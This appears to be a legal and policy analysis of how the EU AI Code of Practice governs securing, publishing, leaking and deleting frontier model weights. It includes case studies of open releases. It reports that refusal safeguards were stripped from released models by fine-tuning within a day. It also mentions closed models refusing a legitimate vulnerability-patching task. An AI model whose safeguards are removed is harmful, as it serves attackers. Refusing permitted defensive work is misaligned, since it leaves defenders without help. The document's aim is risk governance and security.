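A hypothetical provider publishes the weights of a new model on 1 March. On its servers, it also has a test version without refusal training, a checkpoint from halfway through the training run, and a larger unreleased model.

| Version | Duty under Commitment 6 | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Published version | Ends | Anyone can download these weights |
| Unpublished version with fewer safeguards | Unclear, probably continues | Its weights are secret, but it may count as part of the published "model" |
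| Earlier checkpoint | Unclear, probably ends | Its weights are secret, but it is probably weaker than the published version and so exempt |
| Larger unreleased model | Continues | It is a different and stronger model, and its weights are secret |

The doubt about the version with fewer safeguards arises because the glossary gives "model" two meanings. The word usually refers to all the versions that together create a systemic risk, but in comparisons, for which the glossary cites Commitment 6, it refers to a single version.

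A provider would have a weak case for no longer guarding its test version if it argued that the two versions are one model and that it has made that model's parameters public. If "model" means every version, "its parameters" should mean the parameters of every version, and some of those are still secret. On that reading, the duty would last until the provider had published or deleted all of them.

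The single-version rule is neater, since each version leaves the commitment when its own weights become public. Whether the rule applies here is arguable, because the end clause doesn't compare anything and the glossary may have mentioned Commitment 6 only because of the exemption for models weaker than an open-weight one. The glossary's more general instruction is to read "model" as the relevant version or versions "as the context requires". The context favours going version by version, because otherwise a company could publish a heavily restricted version and leave the unrestricted one unguarded.

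How much a thief would gain from the unrestricted version depends on how the safeguards work. If the provider only trained the published version to refuse dangerous requests, people can train the refusals away, and stealing the unrestricted version saves them some work. If the provider removed dangerous knowledge from the published version, the unrestricted version may have abilities that are much harder to restore. The exemption probably doesn't cover the unrestricted version in either case, because only models inferior to the published one are exempt, and the unrestricted version is at least as capable.

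The halfway checkpoint is an easier case because the provider's own release is now a downloadable model that outperforms it. The exemption should therefore apply even if the end clause does not. This would not hold for a checkpoint from before the provider removed the dangerous knowledge, which could be better than the release at chemistry even if it is worse at almost everything else.

Publishing a model can make some unpublished versions of it easier to steal. Developers often store a specialised version as an adapter, a small set of extra parameters that modifies a base model. A thief needs both files if the base model is secret, but only the adapter once the base model is public. Stealing a ten-gigabyte adapter would take about 22 hours at one megabit per second, the output limit that made a one-terabyte theft take three months.

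### Servers that hold several models

The provider can't switch off much equipment on 1 March. Only ten of the 25 objectives in Appendix 4, those in Appendices 4.2 and 4.3, are specifically about protecting unreleased parameters and access to them. Most of the rest concern the company's network, staff and security team, which the provider still needs to protect the larger model.

Even those ten objectives stop applying only for the published file. If that file is on the same storage system as the larger, secret model, the provider can't relax the system's access rules, because an intruder could then copy the secret model too. The safest arrangement is to distribute the public weights from machines that hold nothing else.

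The provider should also check that it is uploading the right file. A model family can include dozens of files of the same size with similar names, and an engineer who picks the wrong one could publish the version without safeguards. Before the upload starts, two people should compare the file's hash, a short fingerprint computed from its contents, with the one in the provider's register.

### When a thief publishes the weights

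Suppose someone steals the larger model and posts its weights on a file-sharing network. The end clause doesn't specify who has to make the weights public, so on a literal reading the provider's duty is over.

That would be perverse, because unauthorised release is one of the events that Commitment 6 exists to prevent, and the provider would escape the commitment by failing to keep it. The Code's call for purposive interpretation therefore counts against the literal reading. But no control in Appendix 4 can make the weights secret again, and paying to hide a file that anyone can download doesn't reduce any risk. The most sensible position is that the provider may eventually stop trying to keep that version secret but remains answerable for the security failures that led to the leak.

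The provider shouldn't stop protecting a model on the day of a leak. The posted file may be incomplete or fake, or it may disappear within hours, so the provider should compare it with its own copy and check whether the public can download it. Weights that a thief keeps, or sells to a few buyers on a criminal forum, are not public. The provider must go on protecting them, because a second theft could put the model in the hands of someone more dangerous than the first thief.

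In the short term, a leak adds to the provider's duties. After its initial report to the AI Office, the provider must send updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The glossary defines resolving an incident as rectifying the harm "if possible" and taking corrective measures to assess and mitigate the related risks. The provider may also have to reassess its Framework. Until it knows how the thief got in, it has to assume that the same route leads to its other models.

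### When a provider publishes weights and then withdraws them

The duty to protect a model lasts "until" the provider's parameters "are made" available, which describes an event. Taken literally, the duty ends at publication and does not revive if the provider later takes the files down. The exemption for weaker models is worded differently, applying while a stronger model's parameters "are" available, which describes a continuing state.

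Ending the duty at open release makes sense for a model that thousands of people have downloaded. In April 2024 Microsoft researchers published WizardLM-2, then soon removed it because they had skipped a required toxicity test. Other people had already copied the weights and went on sharing them, so guarding the originals after that would have achieved little.

Ending the duty makes much less sense after a brief mistake. If an engineer accidentally makes a storage folder public for 40 minutes, the weights in it are available for download in the ordinary sense of the words. But if the server logs show no completed downloads, the weights are still secret and still worth stealing. The Code's definition of insider threats includes accidental leakage, so its drafters plainly regarded such a mistake as a security failure. The provider should restore its protections at once and keep the logs. If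 the logs show a few downloads from unknown addresses, the provider can't tell whether the model is still secret, and the cautious course is to protect it as if it were.

### Copies that partners hold

Giving partners copies of a model does not count as publishing it, however many partners there are. A cloud company that runs the model for its own customers, or a government body that tests it, receives the weights under conditions that aren't available to the public.

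The provider stays responsible for copies of the model held by its partners. Appendix 4.2 requires accountability over "all copies" on "all devices and locations", without limiting this to the provider's own buildings. The Act also refers to the physical infrastructure "of the model", which most naturally includes a rented data centre. So the provider's contract should require the partner to meet the same Security Goal, report breaches in time for the provider to meet its own five-day deadline, and delete its copy when the work ends. For outside evaluators, the Code itself requires "appropriate" information security protocols.

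In January 2024, a model named "miqu" appeared on Hugging Face. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an employee of an early-access customer had leaked it. The file was a quantised copy of an older Mistral model, meaning that it stored each weight with less precision to save space. A leak like this would make it unclear whether the model's parameters counted as public under the end clause, because the full-precision originals were still secret. A quantised copy often performs almost as well, so the originals would give a thief only a modest advantage, mainly in further training.

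### Models that never leave the company

If a provider uses a model only internally and never publishes it, the duty to protect it under Commitment 6 lasts until the provider securely deletes it, unless the exemption ends the duty earlier. But it isn't certain that the Act covers such models.

The Act's duties arguably don't cover a model that stays in-house, because they fall on companies that place general-purpose models on the EU market, and an in-house model has apparently never been on any market. Article 2(6) also excludes models that a company develops and puts into service solely for scientific research and development, and Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market.

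The European Commission takes a broader view of the market. Under its guidelines, using a model in an internal process counts as placing it on the market if the process is essential for providing a product or service to others, or if it affects the rights of people in the EU. A model that writes the code for a company's commercial chatbot might qualify. Recital 97 of the Act excludes some purely internal uses, but the Commission notes in an earlier set of answers that this exclusion covers only models without systemic risk.

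In *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, Pistillo (2025) gives four readings of Article 2(1) that include internal deployment and tests them against the research exceptions. He finds the exception in Article 2(6) particularly complex but argues that the provisions can complement each other. Whether that exception applies probably depends largely on the word "sole". A model that only runs experiments could reasonably qualify, but one that also handles customer data or maintains live products could not.

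The question became more urgent after the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026. According to OpenAI's technical report, which Andrš (2026) quotes in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role in the break-in. Andrš concludes that companies can't assume the Act excludes models they keep in-house.

The Code also suggests that signatories should protect models they use only internally. A signatory's Framework has to take account of the models it is developing or using as well as those it sells, and Measure 4.2 applies to "use" by the signatory itself. The Commission considers a model's lifecycle to begin with the large pre-training run, according to Arnold & Porter's *Generally Speaking* (2025), so a signatory should protect an internal model from that point. But a signatory that never sells its most capable model may never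 have to submit a Model Report on it, so the AI Office may see only the Framework's high-level account of how the model is protected unless it asks for more.

### Deleting weights securely

The Code doesn't define "securely deleted". A provider has to find every copy, make each one unrecoverable, and be able to show that it did. Moving a file to the recycle bin isn't enough, since the computer usually removes only the reference to the file and leaves the data on the disk.

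Finding the copies is the hardest part. A widely used model may be on hundreds of servers, in several generations of backups, at two or three cloud companies and with an evaluator. Engineers may also have made quantised copies or saved the weights under another name. The register that Appendix 4.2 requires is the obvious place to start, but people may not have recorded every copy, so the provider should also search its storage for files with matching sizes and hashes. Adapters and later versions may need separate decisions, because deleting one version doesn't delete a model that the provider trained from it.

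The best-known guidance on erasing data is Special Publication 800-88 from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which NIST revised in September 2025. It defines three levels of sanitisation:

- Clearing overwrites the data with ordinary commands and protects against simple recovery tools.
- Purging makes recovery infeasible even with state-of-the-art laboratory techniques, and may leave the device usable.
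- Destroying has the same effect on the data and also ruins the device, for example by shredding or melting it.

The Code doesn't refer to this guidance, but its minimum Security Goal can help a provider choose a level. The goal covers teams of ten professionals with €1 million, who could afford laboratory work on a discarded drive, so clearing would be too weak for a drive that leaves the provider's control. Solid-state drives also call for caution because they keep spare memory that ordinary overwriting doesn't reach.

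Cryptographic erasure, one of the purging techniques, suits model weights well. The provider destroys the encryption key, which makes every copy encrypted with it unreadable at once, including old backup tapes. This works only if the device never held the weights unencrypted and the provider destroys every copy of the key, including backups. A provider that has followed Appendix 4.2 is well placed to meet the first condition, since the appendix calls for at least 256-bit encryption in storage and allows decryption only into temporary memory. But the provider has to plan ahead, because if one key protects both an old model and its successor, destroying it makes both unreadable.

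Nobody can prove that no copy exists anywhere, but a provider can show that it accounted for every entry in its register. For each device, it should record the serial number, the method, the date, the person responsible and how the result was checked. Partners should supply the same records for their copies. The 2025 revision of the NIST guidance focuses more on running an organisation-wide programme and refers readers to other standards, such as IEEE 2883, for device-specific techniques.

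The Code requires providers to keep documentation for ten years, but this rule doesn't cover the weights. A provider should still wait before deleting a model that the AI Office is investigating, since the Commission may want to evaluate it.

### Anthropic's promise to keep its weights

In November 2025 Anthropic committed to preserving the weights of all models it offers to the public or deploys for significant internal use, for at least as long as the company exists. It gives the public access to its models but doesn't publish their weights. Its reasons for the commitment included some users' attachment to particular models, the value of old models for research, and the possibility that models have preferences about being replaced.

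As long as Anthropic keeps this promise and doesn't publish the weights, neither event in the end clause will occur. In practice, the exemption will usually end the duty to protect a Claude model, though a strict reading of the end clause alone might suggest that the duty lasts for decades. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for instance, is already far behind the downloadable Kimi K3 on Epoch AI's index. If "inferior" refers to dangerous capabilities, the exemption may take longer to apply, but open-weight models will probably overtake today's closed ones there as well.

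Until then, the burden needn't be heavy. Nobody has to be able to run an archived model, so the company can keep two or three encrypted copies offline in separate vaults and divide the key so that any three of five trusted people can restore the key together. This leaves an attacker few ways to steal the model. But if three of those people lose their parts, nobody can decrypt the copies, which amounts to the deletion the company promised to avoid.

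Preserving a model is harder to reconcile with security if the model turns out to be extremely dangerous. Deleting it would make theft impossible, whereas archiving it only makes theft unlikely. Anthropic could reasonably answer that it may need the model to study what went wrong, though it could keep fewer copies for that purpose than a commercial model needs.

### Whether the Code can end a duty under the Act

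A signatory that follows the Code's clause on when the duty ends could still, in theory, breach the Act, because Article 55(1)(d), reprinted in Holistic AI's *Article 55*, contains no exception for published weights.

The legislature knew how to write an exception for open-source models. Article 53(2) explicitly exempts their providers from documentation duties, but not if the models pose systemic risk, as the European Commission's *Article 53* shows. In its answers about the guidelines, the Commission states that providers of models with systemic risk must meet every obligation whether or not the model is open-source. It seems odd for a voluntary code to end security duties for these models on open release when the Act keeps even their documentation duties in place.

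A code also ranks below the Act. Article 56, as quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 56 Codes of Practice*, requires the AI Office and the AI Board to aim to ensure that codes "cover at least the obligations" in Articles 53 and 55, so the Act sets a minimum. According to a passage quoted by Paul Weiss, the Code is meant to help providers meet existing obligations "without creating new ones". If it can't add duties, it presumably can't abolish them either. The Commission also extends a model's lifecycle through all later deployment and use, and people go on using a model long after its weights are public.

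The end clause interprets the word "adequate" rather than creating an exception. How much protection is adequate depends on the risk, and once a file is public, keeping it secret prevents no harm, so adequate protection no longer includes secrecy. Recital 115 supports this reading with the words "if appropriate". The Code's drafters left those words out of Commitment 6, but the end clause can be seen as restoring part of their meaning.

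Signatories can also point to official approval. The August 2025 finding that the Code is adequate covered its security measures under Article 55(1)(d), according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission and AI Board determined General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice*. The European Commission has also promised to focus its enforcement on adherence to the Code. If it fined a signatory for relying on the end clause, the company could therefore argue that it had a legitimate expectation, which EU law protects in some circumstances. The argument might fail, because following the Code brings no presumption of conformity and only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

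The second view is more convincing for the secrecy of the published weights, but much less so for everything else that Article 55(1)(d) protects. Like the exemption for weaker models, the end clause is flawed because it also lifts the protections against sabotage, although its rationale covers only confidentiality. Many providers will keep running a model for customers after publishing it, and those customers still need an unaltered copy. A provider that still hosts a published model should therefore keep its protections against tampering and treat the end clause only as permission to stop keeping the weights secret.

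The AI Office could clear up much of this in guidance, and it chairs a taskforce of signatories meant to ensure the Code is applied coherently. It has also promised to review the Code at least every two years, so the first review is due by July 2027. One added sentence could confirm that the duty ends separately for each version of a model, and only for secrecy. Signatories would then have to decide whether to sign the new text, and they may withdraw from the Code at any time. Withdrawal would free them from Commitment 6, but Article 55 would still apply, and they could no longer rely on the end clause to argue about what Article 55 requires.

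## Deciding whether to publish the weights, and what duties remain afterwards

The Code allows a signatory to publish the weights of even its most capable model, without asking permission, if it has judged the risk acceptable. Publication ends the duty to keep those weights secret, so the provider must rely on that judgement instead of encryption, access controls and background checks. The judgement also has to be right the first time. Amazon published a model called Ergo on 1 December 2026, and by the next day, according to KIberblick's *Amazon Ergo* (2026), versions with its safeguards removed were circulating.

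### What a provider has to do before release

Under Measure 1.1, a provider must approve its Framework at least two weeks before a model goes on the market. By the market date, it must also have completed a full risk assessment, in which it identifies the systemic risks, analyses each one and decides whether they are acceptable. If they aren't, it adds protections and assesses the model again.

Zacherl's edition of the Code lists "release and distribution strategies" and "vulnerability to adversarial removal of guardrails" among the sources of systemic risk. A provider that assessed a model for use through an API therefore can't simply reuse that assessment when it decides to publish the weights, because the assessment will have relied on filters and account checks that don't apply to a downloaded copy. Under Measure 7.6, a provider that deliberately changes a model must finish a new assessment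 and update its Model Report before the change reaches the market. Publishing the weights doesn't change the model itself, but it changes what people can do with it so much that the same rule should apply.

Measure 5.1 requires safeguards that are "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", including fine-tuning attacks, given how the provider distributes the model. Refusal training might meet that standard when users reach the model through an API, but not when they can download it. A provider that wants to publish the weights can try to show that its safeguards withstand retraining. Otherwise it has to show that the risk would be acceptable without them.

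The safety margin in Measure 4.1 should also be wider when the weights will be published. A provider that hosts a model can test it again in six months and withdraw it if necessary, so the margin has to cover about six months of improvements in tools and techniques. A provider that publishes the weights cannot withdraw them, so its margin has to last for as long as people find the model useful.

For example, a model might score 50% on a set of attack tasks when the provider considers 70% unacceptable. The test may have understated the model's ability by 5 points, and outsiders' improvements might add 4 points every six months. If the provider hosts the model and reviews it again in six months, a cautious estimate for that review is 59%. If it publishes the weights and people use the model for two and a half years, the estimate rises to 75%, which is over the limit, so the provider should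 not publish.

The results go into the Model Report, which must compare the model's risk when safeguards are in place to its risk when "fully elicited", meaning that testers have drawn out everything it can do. For an open release, the fully elicited risk matters most.

The timing of the report is a weakness when a provider publishes the weights, because the provider can still use the extension of up to 15 business days for the full version. By the time the AI Office reads that version, thousands of people may have copies of the weights, whereas the Office could still have a provider withdraw a hosted model.

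### Which controls a provider loses

Like a stolen model, a published one can't be recalled, but it spreads faster because copying it is legal and easy. The smallest official version of Ergo is 626 gigabytes, KIberblick reports. Downloading it takes about 85 minutes at one gigabit per second.

| Control | While only the provider hosts the model | After publication |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering requests and answers | Covers every user | Covers only the provider's own service |
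| Vetting and banning users | Can cut off anyone | Has no effect on downloaded copies |
| Usage logs | Can reveal misuse as it happens | Record nothing from private copies |
| Fixing a flaw | Replaces the model for everyone | Produces a new version that nobody has to install |
| Withdrawal or recall | Ends access | Removes only the copies that others agree to delete |
| Licence terms | The provider can suspend violators | The provider has to find violators and take them to court |

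Releasing a safer version of a published model does not stop the people most likely to misuse it. A hospital that uses the model will probably install the new version, but a criminal who wants to exploit the flaw will keep the old file.

Hardware requirements provide some protection for a while. Ergo needs at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips or four of its newer GB300s, which rules out running it on a home computer. But anyone with enough money can rent such machines, and later chips will make the model cheaper to run. A provider should therefore rely on hardware requirements for at most part of its safety margin.

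### What happens to safeguards after release

Before publishing gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI asked whether an attacker could fine-tune the model to reach "High" capability in biology and chemistry or in cyber. It also asked whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology (*gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card*, 2025).

To answer the first question, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, retrained the model as an attacker might, to make it as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. For biology, they collected tasks related to creating threats and trained the model on them, with access to web browsing, using reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. For cybersecurity, they trained it to write and run code to solve capture-the-flag challenges, which are exercises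 in breaking into deliberately vulnerable systems.

The retrained model still did worse than OpenAI's closed o3, which OpenAI had rated below High in both fields. OpenAI also found that another open-weight model already matched or nearly matched gpt-oss-120b on most of the biology tests. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add slightly to the biological capabilities of open models.

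OpenAI assumed that attackers would remove the model's safeguards by fine-tuning and tested how dangerous it would then be. This is the right test for an open release, though OpenAI did not find safeguards that survive fine-tuning. OpenAI has better training methods than most attackers, so its estimate of the danger was probably cautious for 2025. The estimate is less reassuring about later years, when outsiders will have better methods and the weights will still be available. The study also covered only two of the risks that the Code requires every signatory to examine, leaving out manipulation and loss of control.

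The same test can rule out a release. Two days after releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI launched GPT-5. As a precaution, it treated GPT-5's main reasoning model as having High capability in biology, and it kept that model's weights secret.

Another approach is to keep the model from learning the dangerous material. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested this by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data with text about biological threats filtered out. The researchers then tried to put the knowledge back by fine-tuning the models on such text. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of this fine-tuning, more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added after training. Earlier safeguards of that kind had typically failed within a few dozen steps. The researchers found no loss of ability on unrelated subjects.

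This is the best evidence that a safeguard can survive publication, but the filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt or through a search tool. Filtering reduces what a model knows, but it doesn't make the model less helpful to someone who already has the documents. The models were also far smaller than Ergo, which has 1.1 trillion parameters, and a larger model might work out more of the missing knowledge from what remains. Filtering would probably also do less to reduce cyber risk, since much of what an attacker needs is ordinary programming skill.

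Researchers had not solved the problem by the following year. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists 16 unsolved problems, from training data to tracking models after release. Safeguards can also disappear by accident. Hammoud and colleagues (2024), cited in the paper, found that when developers merge several models, a single unsafe one can spread its behaviour to the merged model.

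The modified versions of Ergo are weaker evidence than a controlled study, since removing a model's refusals doesn't prove that it can do anything dangerous. But they do show how quickly people remove them, so a provider that relies on refusals in a published model should assume they will last about a day.

### Duties that continue after publication

Only the security commitment ends when the weights become public. A signatory must still:

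- monitor the model for as long as it remains on the market;
- give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to it, unless it qualifies as similarly safe or safer than an existing model;
- report serious incidents that its model led to, directly or indirectly, and keep the records for at least five years;
- update the Model Report when its case for acceptable risk weakens, and at least every six months if the model is among its most capable and has changed;
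- review its Framework at least every 12 months.

The deadline for a first incident report depends on the harm. A provider has two days after learning that its model was involved in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment.

For a published model, these deadlines are less demanding than they look, because they run only from when the provider learns of the model's involvement in an incident. If a criminal gang runs the model on its own servers, the provider may never find out. Measure 9.1 partly compensates by requiring signatories to review police reports, news and research papers, and to make it easy for users and companies that modify the model to report incidents. The Code's examples of monitoring also include watching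 public forums, software repositories and known malware for signs of the model.

A provider that also hosts the model can monitor its own service, though perhaps not closely. Amazon sells access to Ergo through its cloud platform, Bedrock, and says that Bedrock doesn't store customers' data. This protects privacy but leaves less to examine after an incident.

Public download makes it easier to give evaluators access, because the Code accepts it as one way to do so. Evaluators should also get the version with the fewest safeguards, so a provider that published only the version trained to refuse still has to arrange access to the other one.

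Monitoring ends when the provider retires the model, but it is hard to say when a model whose weights are public has been retired. A company could take down its own download page and call the model retired while other sites still distribute it. On a literal reading, that would end the monitoring duty, because the provider no longer makes the model available. But the risk would be unchanged, and the Code's call for purposive interpretation suggests that the provider should continue at least basic monitoring while the model remains in wide use.

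The six-monthly update raises a similar difficulty, because a provider can skip it if the model's capabilities, tendencies and affordances haven't changed. The published file never changes, but outsiders may build tools that let the model do far more. The general rule in Measure 7.6 should cover this, since it includes additional tools as a reason to update the report.

Measure 4.2 lists withdrawal and recall among the responses to unacceptable risk, but neither will do much once the weights are public. If the new assessment finds that the risk has become unacceptable, the provider can still warn the AI Office and the likely targets, release tools that help defenders, and hold back the next model, though none of these steps can undo the release.

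### Why Article 53(2) doesn't help the most capable open models

Article 53(2) of the Act excuses providers of free and open-source models from keeping technical documentation for the authorities and from giving information to companies that build on the model. This exemption doesn't cover models with systemic risk.

The distinction makes sense. A company that downloads a model with its weights, a description of its architecture and instructions for use already has much of what the documents would contain. But publishing a model doesn't show whether it can help to plan a chemical attack, and it gives people who might use it that way unrestricted access. The exception never covered the risk assessment and cybersecurity duties in Article 55, so they would apply even without its last clause.

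Many open-weight models wouldn't qualify in any case, because their licences aren't open-source licences. Ergo's licence, for example, allows commercial use and modification, but a company that sells access to the model needs a separate contract once its total revenue reaches $20 million in 12 months. It also forbids deliberately bypassing the safeguards, so people who use the altered versions breach it. KIberblick concludes that the licence is generous but not open source.

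### When someone who modifies a model becomes its provider

Anyone can fine-tune a published model and release the result. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that does so becomes the provider of the new version if the fine-tuning used more than a third as much computing as the original model's training. If the original is a model with systemic risk and the company can't find out or estimate how much computing its training used, the limit is a third of 10^25 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

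That is far more than anyone needs to remove safeguards. The longest attacks in *Deep Ignorance* used 300 million tokens. Fine-tuning Ergo on that many would take 6 × 55 billion × 300 million, or about 10^20 FLOP, by the usual rule of thumb, which counts only the parameters that a model uses for each token. This is less than 1/30,000 of the limit.

The person who strips a model of its safeguards and posts it online is therefore almost never a provider under the Act, although other laws may apply. The original provider isn't responsible for everything that strangers do with its model. But it could foresee that someone would remove the refusals, so it has to include this risk in its assessment before release, and the threshold means no one else has to assess it.

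A company that exceeds the limit takes on full duties for a model with systemic risk. The Code's transparency chapter limits a modifier's documentation to the changes it made, but the safety and security chapter has no similar provision. The company may have to provide more security than the original developer. If it improves a public model and keeps the result private, Commitment 6 applies to the new weights even though anyone can download the original ones.

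### Mistral Large 4

Mistral, a signatory to the Code, opened a preview of Mistral Large 4 through its API on 6 October 2026 and published the weights at the end of the month (Nolan, *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model*, 29 October 2026). The model has a trillion parameters and uses 49 billion at a time.

Mistral Large 4 probably falls under the systemic-risk rules, which presume systemic risk above 10^25 FLOP of training compute. *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model* (Franzen, 2026) reports that training took roughly two months on 4,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, though Mistral gives the number as 3,800. Each chip can perform about 2.5 × 10^15 operations a second at the precision common in training, so 3,800 chips could perform at most 4.9 × 10^25 FLOP in 60 days. Training runs often achieve 30% to 40% of the maximum,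 which would mean between 1.5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^25 FLOP. Mistral would have stayed below the threshold only if it achieved less than about 20%.

A second estimate leaves more doubt. A model with 49 billion active parameters reaches 10^25 FLOP after training on about 34 trillion tokens. That is a lot of text, but Alibaba reported using 36 trillion tokens for Qwen3. Compute used for reinforcement learning also counts towards the total, and Mistral did a good deal of reinforcement learning.

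Mistral's own publicity would make the presumption of systemic risk hard to contest. The company ranks the preview among the top five models on an independent cyber index. On one of its tests, reproducing and then patching a real software flaw, the preview scored 82%, higher than any other model. Part of that lead is misleading because, as Mistral explains, several leading closed models scored near zero after refusing the task. Their scores reflect their safeguards more than their abilities.

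The preview was a sensible way to stage the release. For three weeks, security companies, vetted partners and state authorities tested a version with less moderation and stronger cyber capabilities. That version was closer than the public one to what an attacker could make from the weights. Ordinary API users can't provide this kind of evidence because they can't retrain the model.

However, Mistral kept training the model throughout the preview, so the version it published differed from the one those testers had at the start. The model's score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line work, rose from 28% to 41%. Mistral calls the improvements in coding and defensive cybersecurity massive. The same skills help attackers, so tests of the early version may have understated the risk of the final one.

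The Code gives 20 business days as a suitable period for most evaluations, and the planned preview lasted only 15. Mistral could have rerun existing tests on the final weights in much less time, but a new evaluation of normal length wouldn't have fitted into the preview.

The main safety figure Mistral published with the weights was a refusal rate. The model refused 96.6% of malicious cyber requests across three sets of test prompts, compared with 94% for Kimi K3 and 51% for DeepSeek V4-Pro. This is useful to a company choosing a model for its staff, but it doesn't show how the model behaves after someone has tried to train the refusals away, which is what Measure 5.1 concerns. Mistral may have covered this in its Model Report, which it doesn't have to publish in full.

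The order of events matters. If the preview counted as placing the model on the market, the Model Report was due on 6 October. If Mistral had used the full extension of 15 business days, the report would have been due on 27 October, the day it had planned to release the weights.

### Amazon's Ergo

Amazon, also a signatory, released Ergo's weights without such a preview. If the systemic-risk rules cover the model and Amazon uses the same extension, the AI Office may not receive the full report until 22 December, three weeks after the first downloads.

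It is uncertain whether the rules cover Ergo. With 55 billion active parameters, it would cross the compute threshold after about 30 trillion tokens of training. Its test results are mixed. Amazon (2026) reports that Ergo scored 74.2% on DeepSWE, a software engineering test, while Claude Opus 5.5, one of the best closed models, scored 71.3%. Ergo scored far lower than Opus 5.5 on a set of scientific tasks (21.3% against 61.2%) and on Amazon's own test of very long tasks (20.5% against 60.1%). Amazon could use the weaker results to argue that Ergo doesn't match the most advanced models, as the definition of systemic risk requires. The Act obliges the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, which is the proper place to settle such cases.

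Whether a model has systemic risk matters because the safety and security chapter does not restrict the release of a model without it. A provider could publish such a model without a full assessment or a Model Report.

Amazon's voluntary *Frontier Model Safety Framework* applies either way. Before deployment, Amazon runs "maximal capability evaluations" to find the limits of what a model can do. If the model reaches a critical threshold, Amazon won't deploy it without adequate safeguards, which it evaluates separately. The framework concentrates on weapons of mass destruction, offensive cyber operations and automated AI research. For a model with systemic risk, Amazon would also have to assess harmful manipulation to meet the Code.

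The decision to release a model's weights depends almost entirely on the first of those evaluations. If Ergo had reached a critical threshold, Amazon would have needed safeguards that survive fine-tuning, and the altered copies that appeared within a day suggest that its refusals didn't. The release was therefore defensible only if Ergo was below the thresholds. That is plausible, since Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, another downloadable model, scored higher than Ergo on most of the public tests that Amazon reported.

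### Chinese developers

Many of the strongest open-weight models come from Chinese companies, and the best known of these companies haven't signed the Code. The Act still applies to them if they place a model on the EU market, which can include offering it for download. A company without a base in the EU must then appoint a representative there. The open-source exception removes that duty only for models without systemic risk.

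Some Chinese models may fall outside the systemic-risk rules because their developers train them efficiently. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5 was well below the compute threshold. The Commission can still designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk based on its capabilities, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel of independent experts.

A developer could also exclude the EU in its licence. Under the Commission's guidelines, a European company that then builds the model into a product and sells it in the EU counts as the model's provider. That would be a serious burden for a small firm, which would have to assess a trillion-parameter model it did not train.

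The Commission can fine a foreign developer or restrict its model on the EU market, and either measure could persuade a company that wants European customers to comply. Neither affects copies of the weights that people already have. The Commission therefore has good reason to talk to Chinese developers before their next releases, whether or not they sign the Code.

### The case for open release

Supporters of open models have a strong argument about control. A hospital or ministry that relies on an API can lose access if the provider changes its terms, raises its prices or comes under political pressure. Mistral argues that losing access during a cyberattack can itself be a critical security risk. According to Nolan, Mistral is selling Large 4 to businesses that worry about losing access to closed models.

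Customers in Amazon's European regions can use Ergo only through a system that may send their requests to data centres anywhere in the world. A company that must keep all processing inside the EU therefore can't use Ergo through Amazon, but it can download the weights and run them on its own servers.

Mistral's other argument is that the safety filters on closed models obstruct defenders, who often have to reproduce a flaw before they can fix it. The near-zero scores of the closed models on its patching test support this. The argument justifies giving defenders a less restricted model, but not giving everyone the weights. Mistral gave selected partners such a version during the preview without publishing anything. Advocates of open release can reply that the developer then decides who counts as a defender, and may leave out a small company in a country it has never considered.

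Publishing the weights also helps safety research, because outsiders can study how safeguards fail and check a developer's claims far more thoroughly with the weights than through an API. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* says that developers also need to share their methods and evaluations, which some who publish weights don't do.

For most models, these benefits easily justify publishing the weights, but under the Code they cannot outweigh an unacceptable risk. A provider can consider them when it justifies where it sets the threshold for unacceptable risk, but Measure 4.2 bars the release of any model over that threshold, however useful it would be.

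### Whether publishing rewards a company for avoiding security

Security is expensive, and publishing a model's weights ends the duty to secure them, so the Code could reward companies for publishing. Whether it does depends on how its security and release rules work together.

Let L be the expected harm if anyone can get the weights, p the probability that they escape despite the provider's security, and A the most harm that the provider can justify as acceptable. Leaving aside misuse of the hosted version, a provider that keeps the weights secret needs

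p × L ≤ A.

Publishing the weights makes p equal to 1, so the condition becomes L ≤ A. If L is 100 and A is 5, security that keeps p at 4% reduces the expected harm to 4, which is acceptable. Publishing would raise it to 100. A provider may therefore publish only models that never needed much protection against theft.

The savings would also be modest. A company with a stronger model in development still has to keep most of its security, and publishing lets competitors offer the same model. Amazon's licence requires larger hosting companies to negotiate a contract, presumably because Amazon wants to keep some of the hosting revenue. Nothing in the Ergo or Mistral releases suggests that either company published to save on security.

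But the reply works only if the provider, which sets both L and A itself, estimates them honestly. A company that wants to publish for commercial reasons can persuade itself that the harm would be small. Such optimism does more damage in a release decision than in a security plan, because a company can strengthen a weak plan later.

A company can also reach a low estimate of risk by arguing that its release adds little to what similar open models already make possible, as OpenAI did for biology with gpt-oss. That is reasonable for one model. But if five developers in turn each publish a model 3 points more capable than the last, each can call its own increase small, and open models end up 15 points more capable without anyone having decided that this was acceptable.

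The Code gives some protection against this. Measure 4.1 requires providers to define tiers by a model's own capabilities, so a company can't simply move the limit each time a competitor publishes a model. A comparison with existing models can support releasing a model below the limit but shouldn't excuse releasing one above it. However, the Code's wording leaves room for a provider to argue otherwise.

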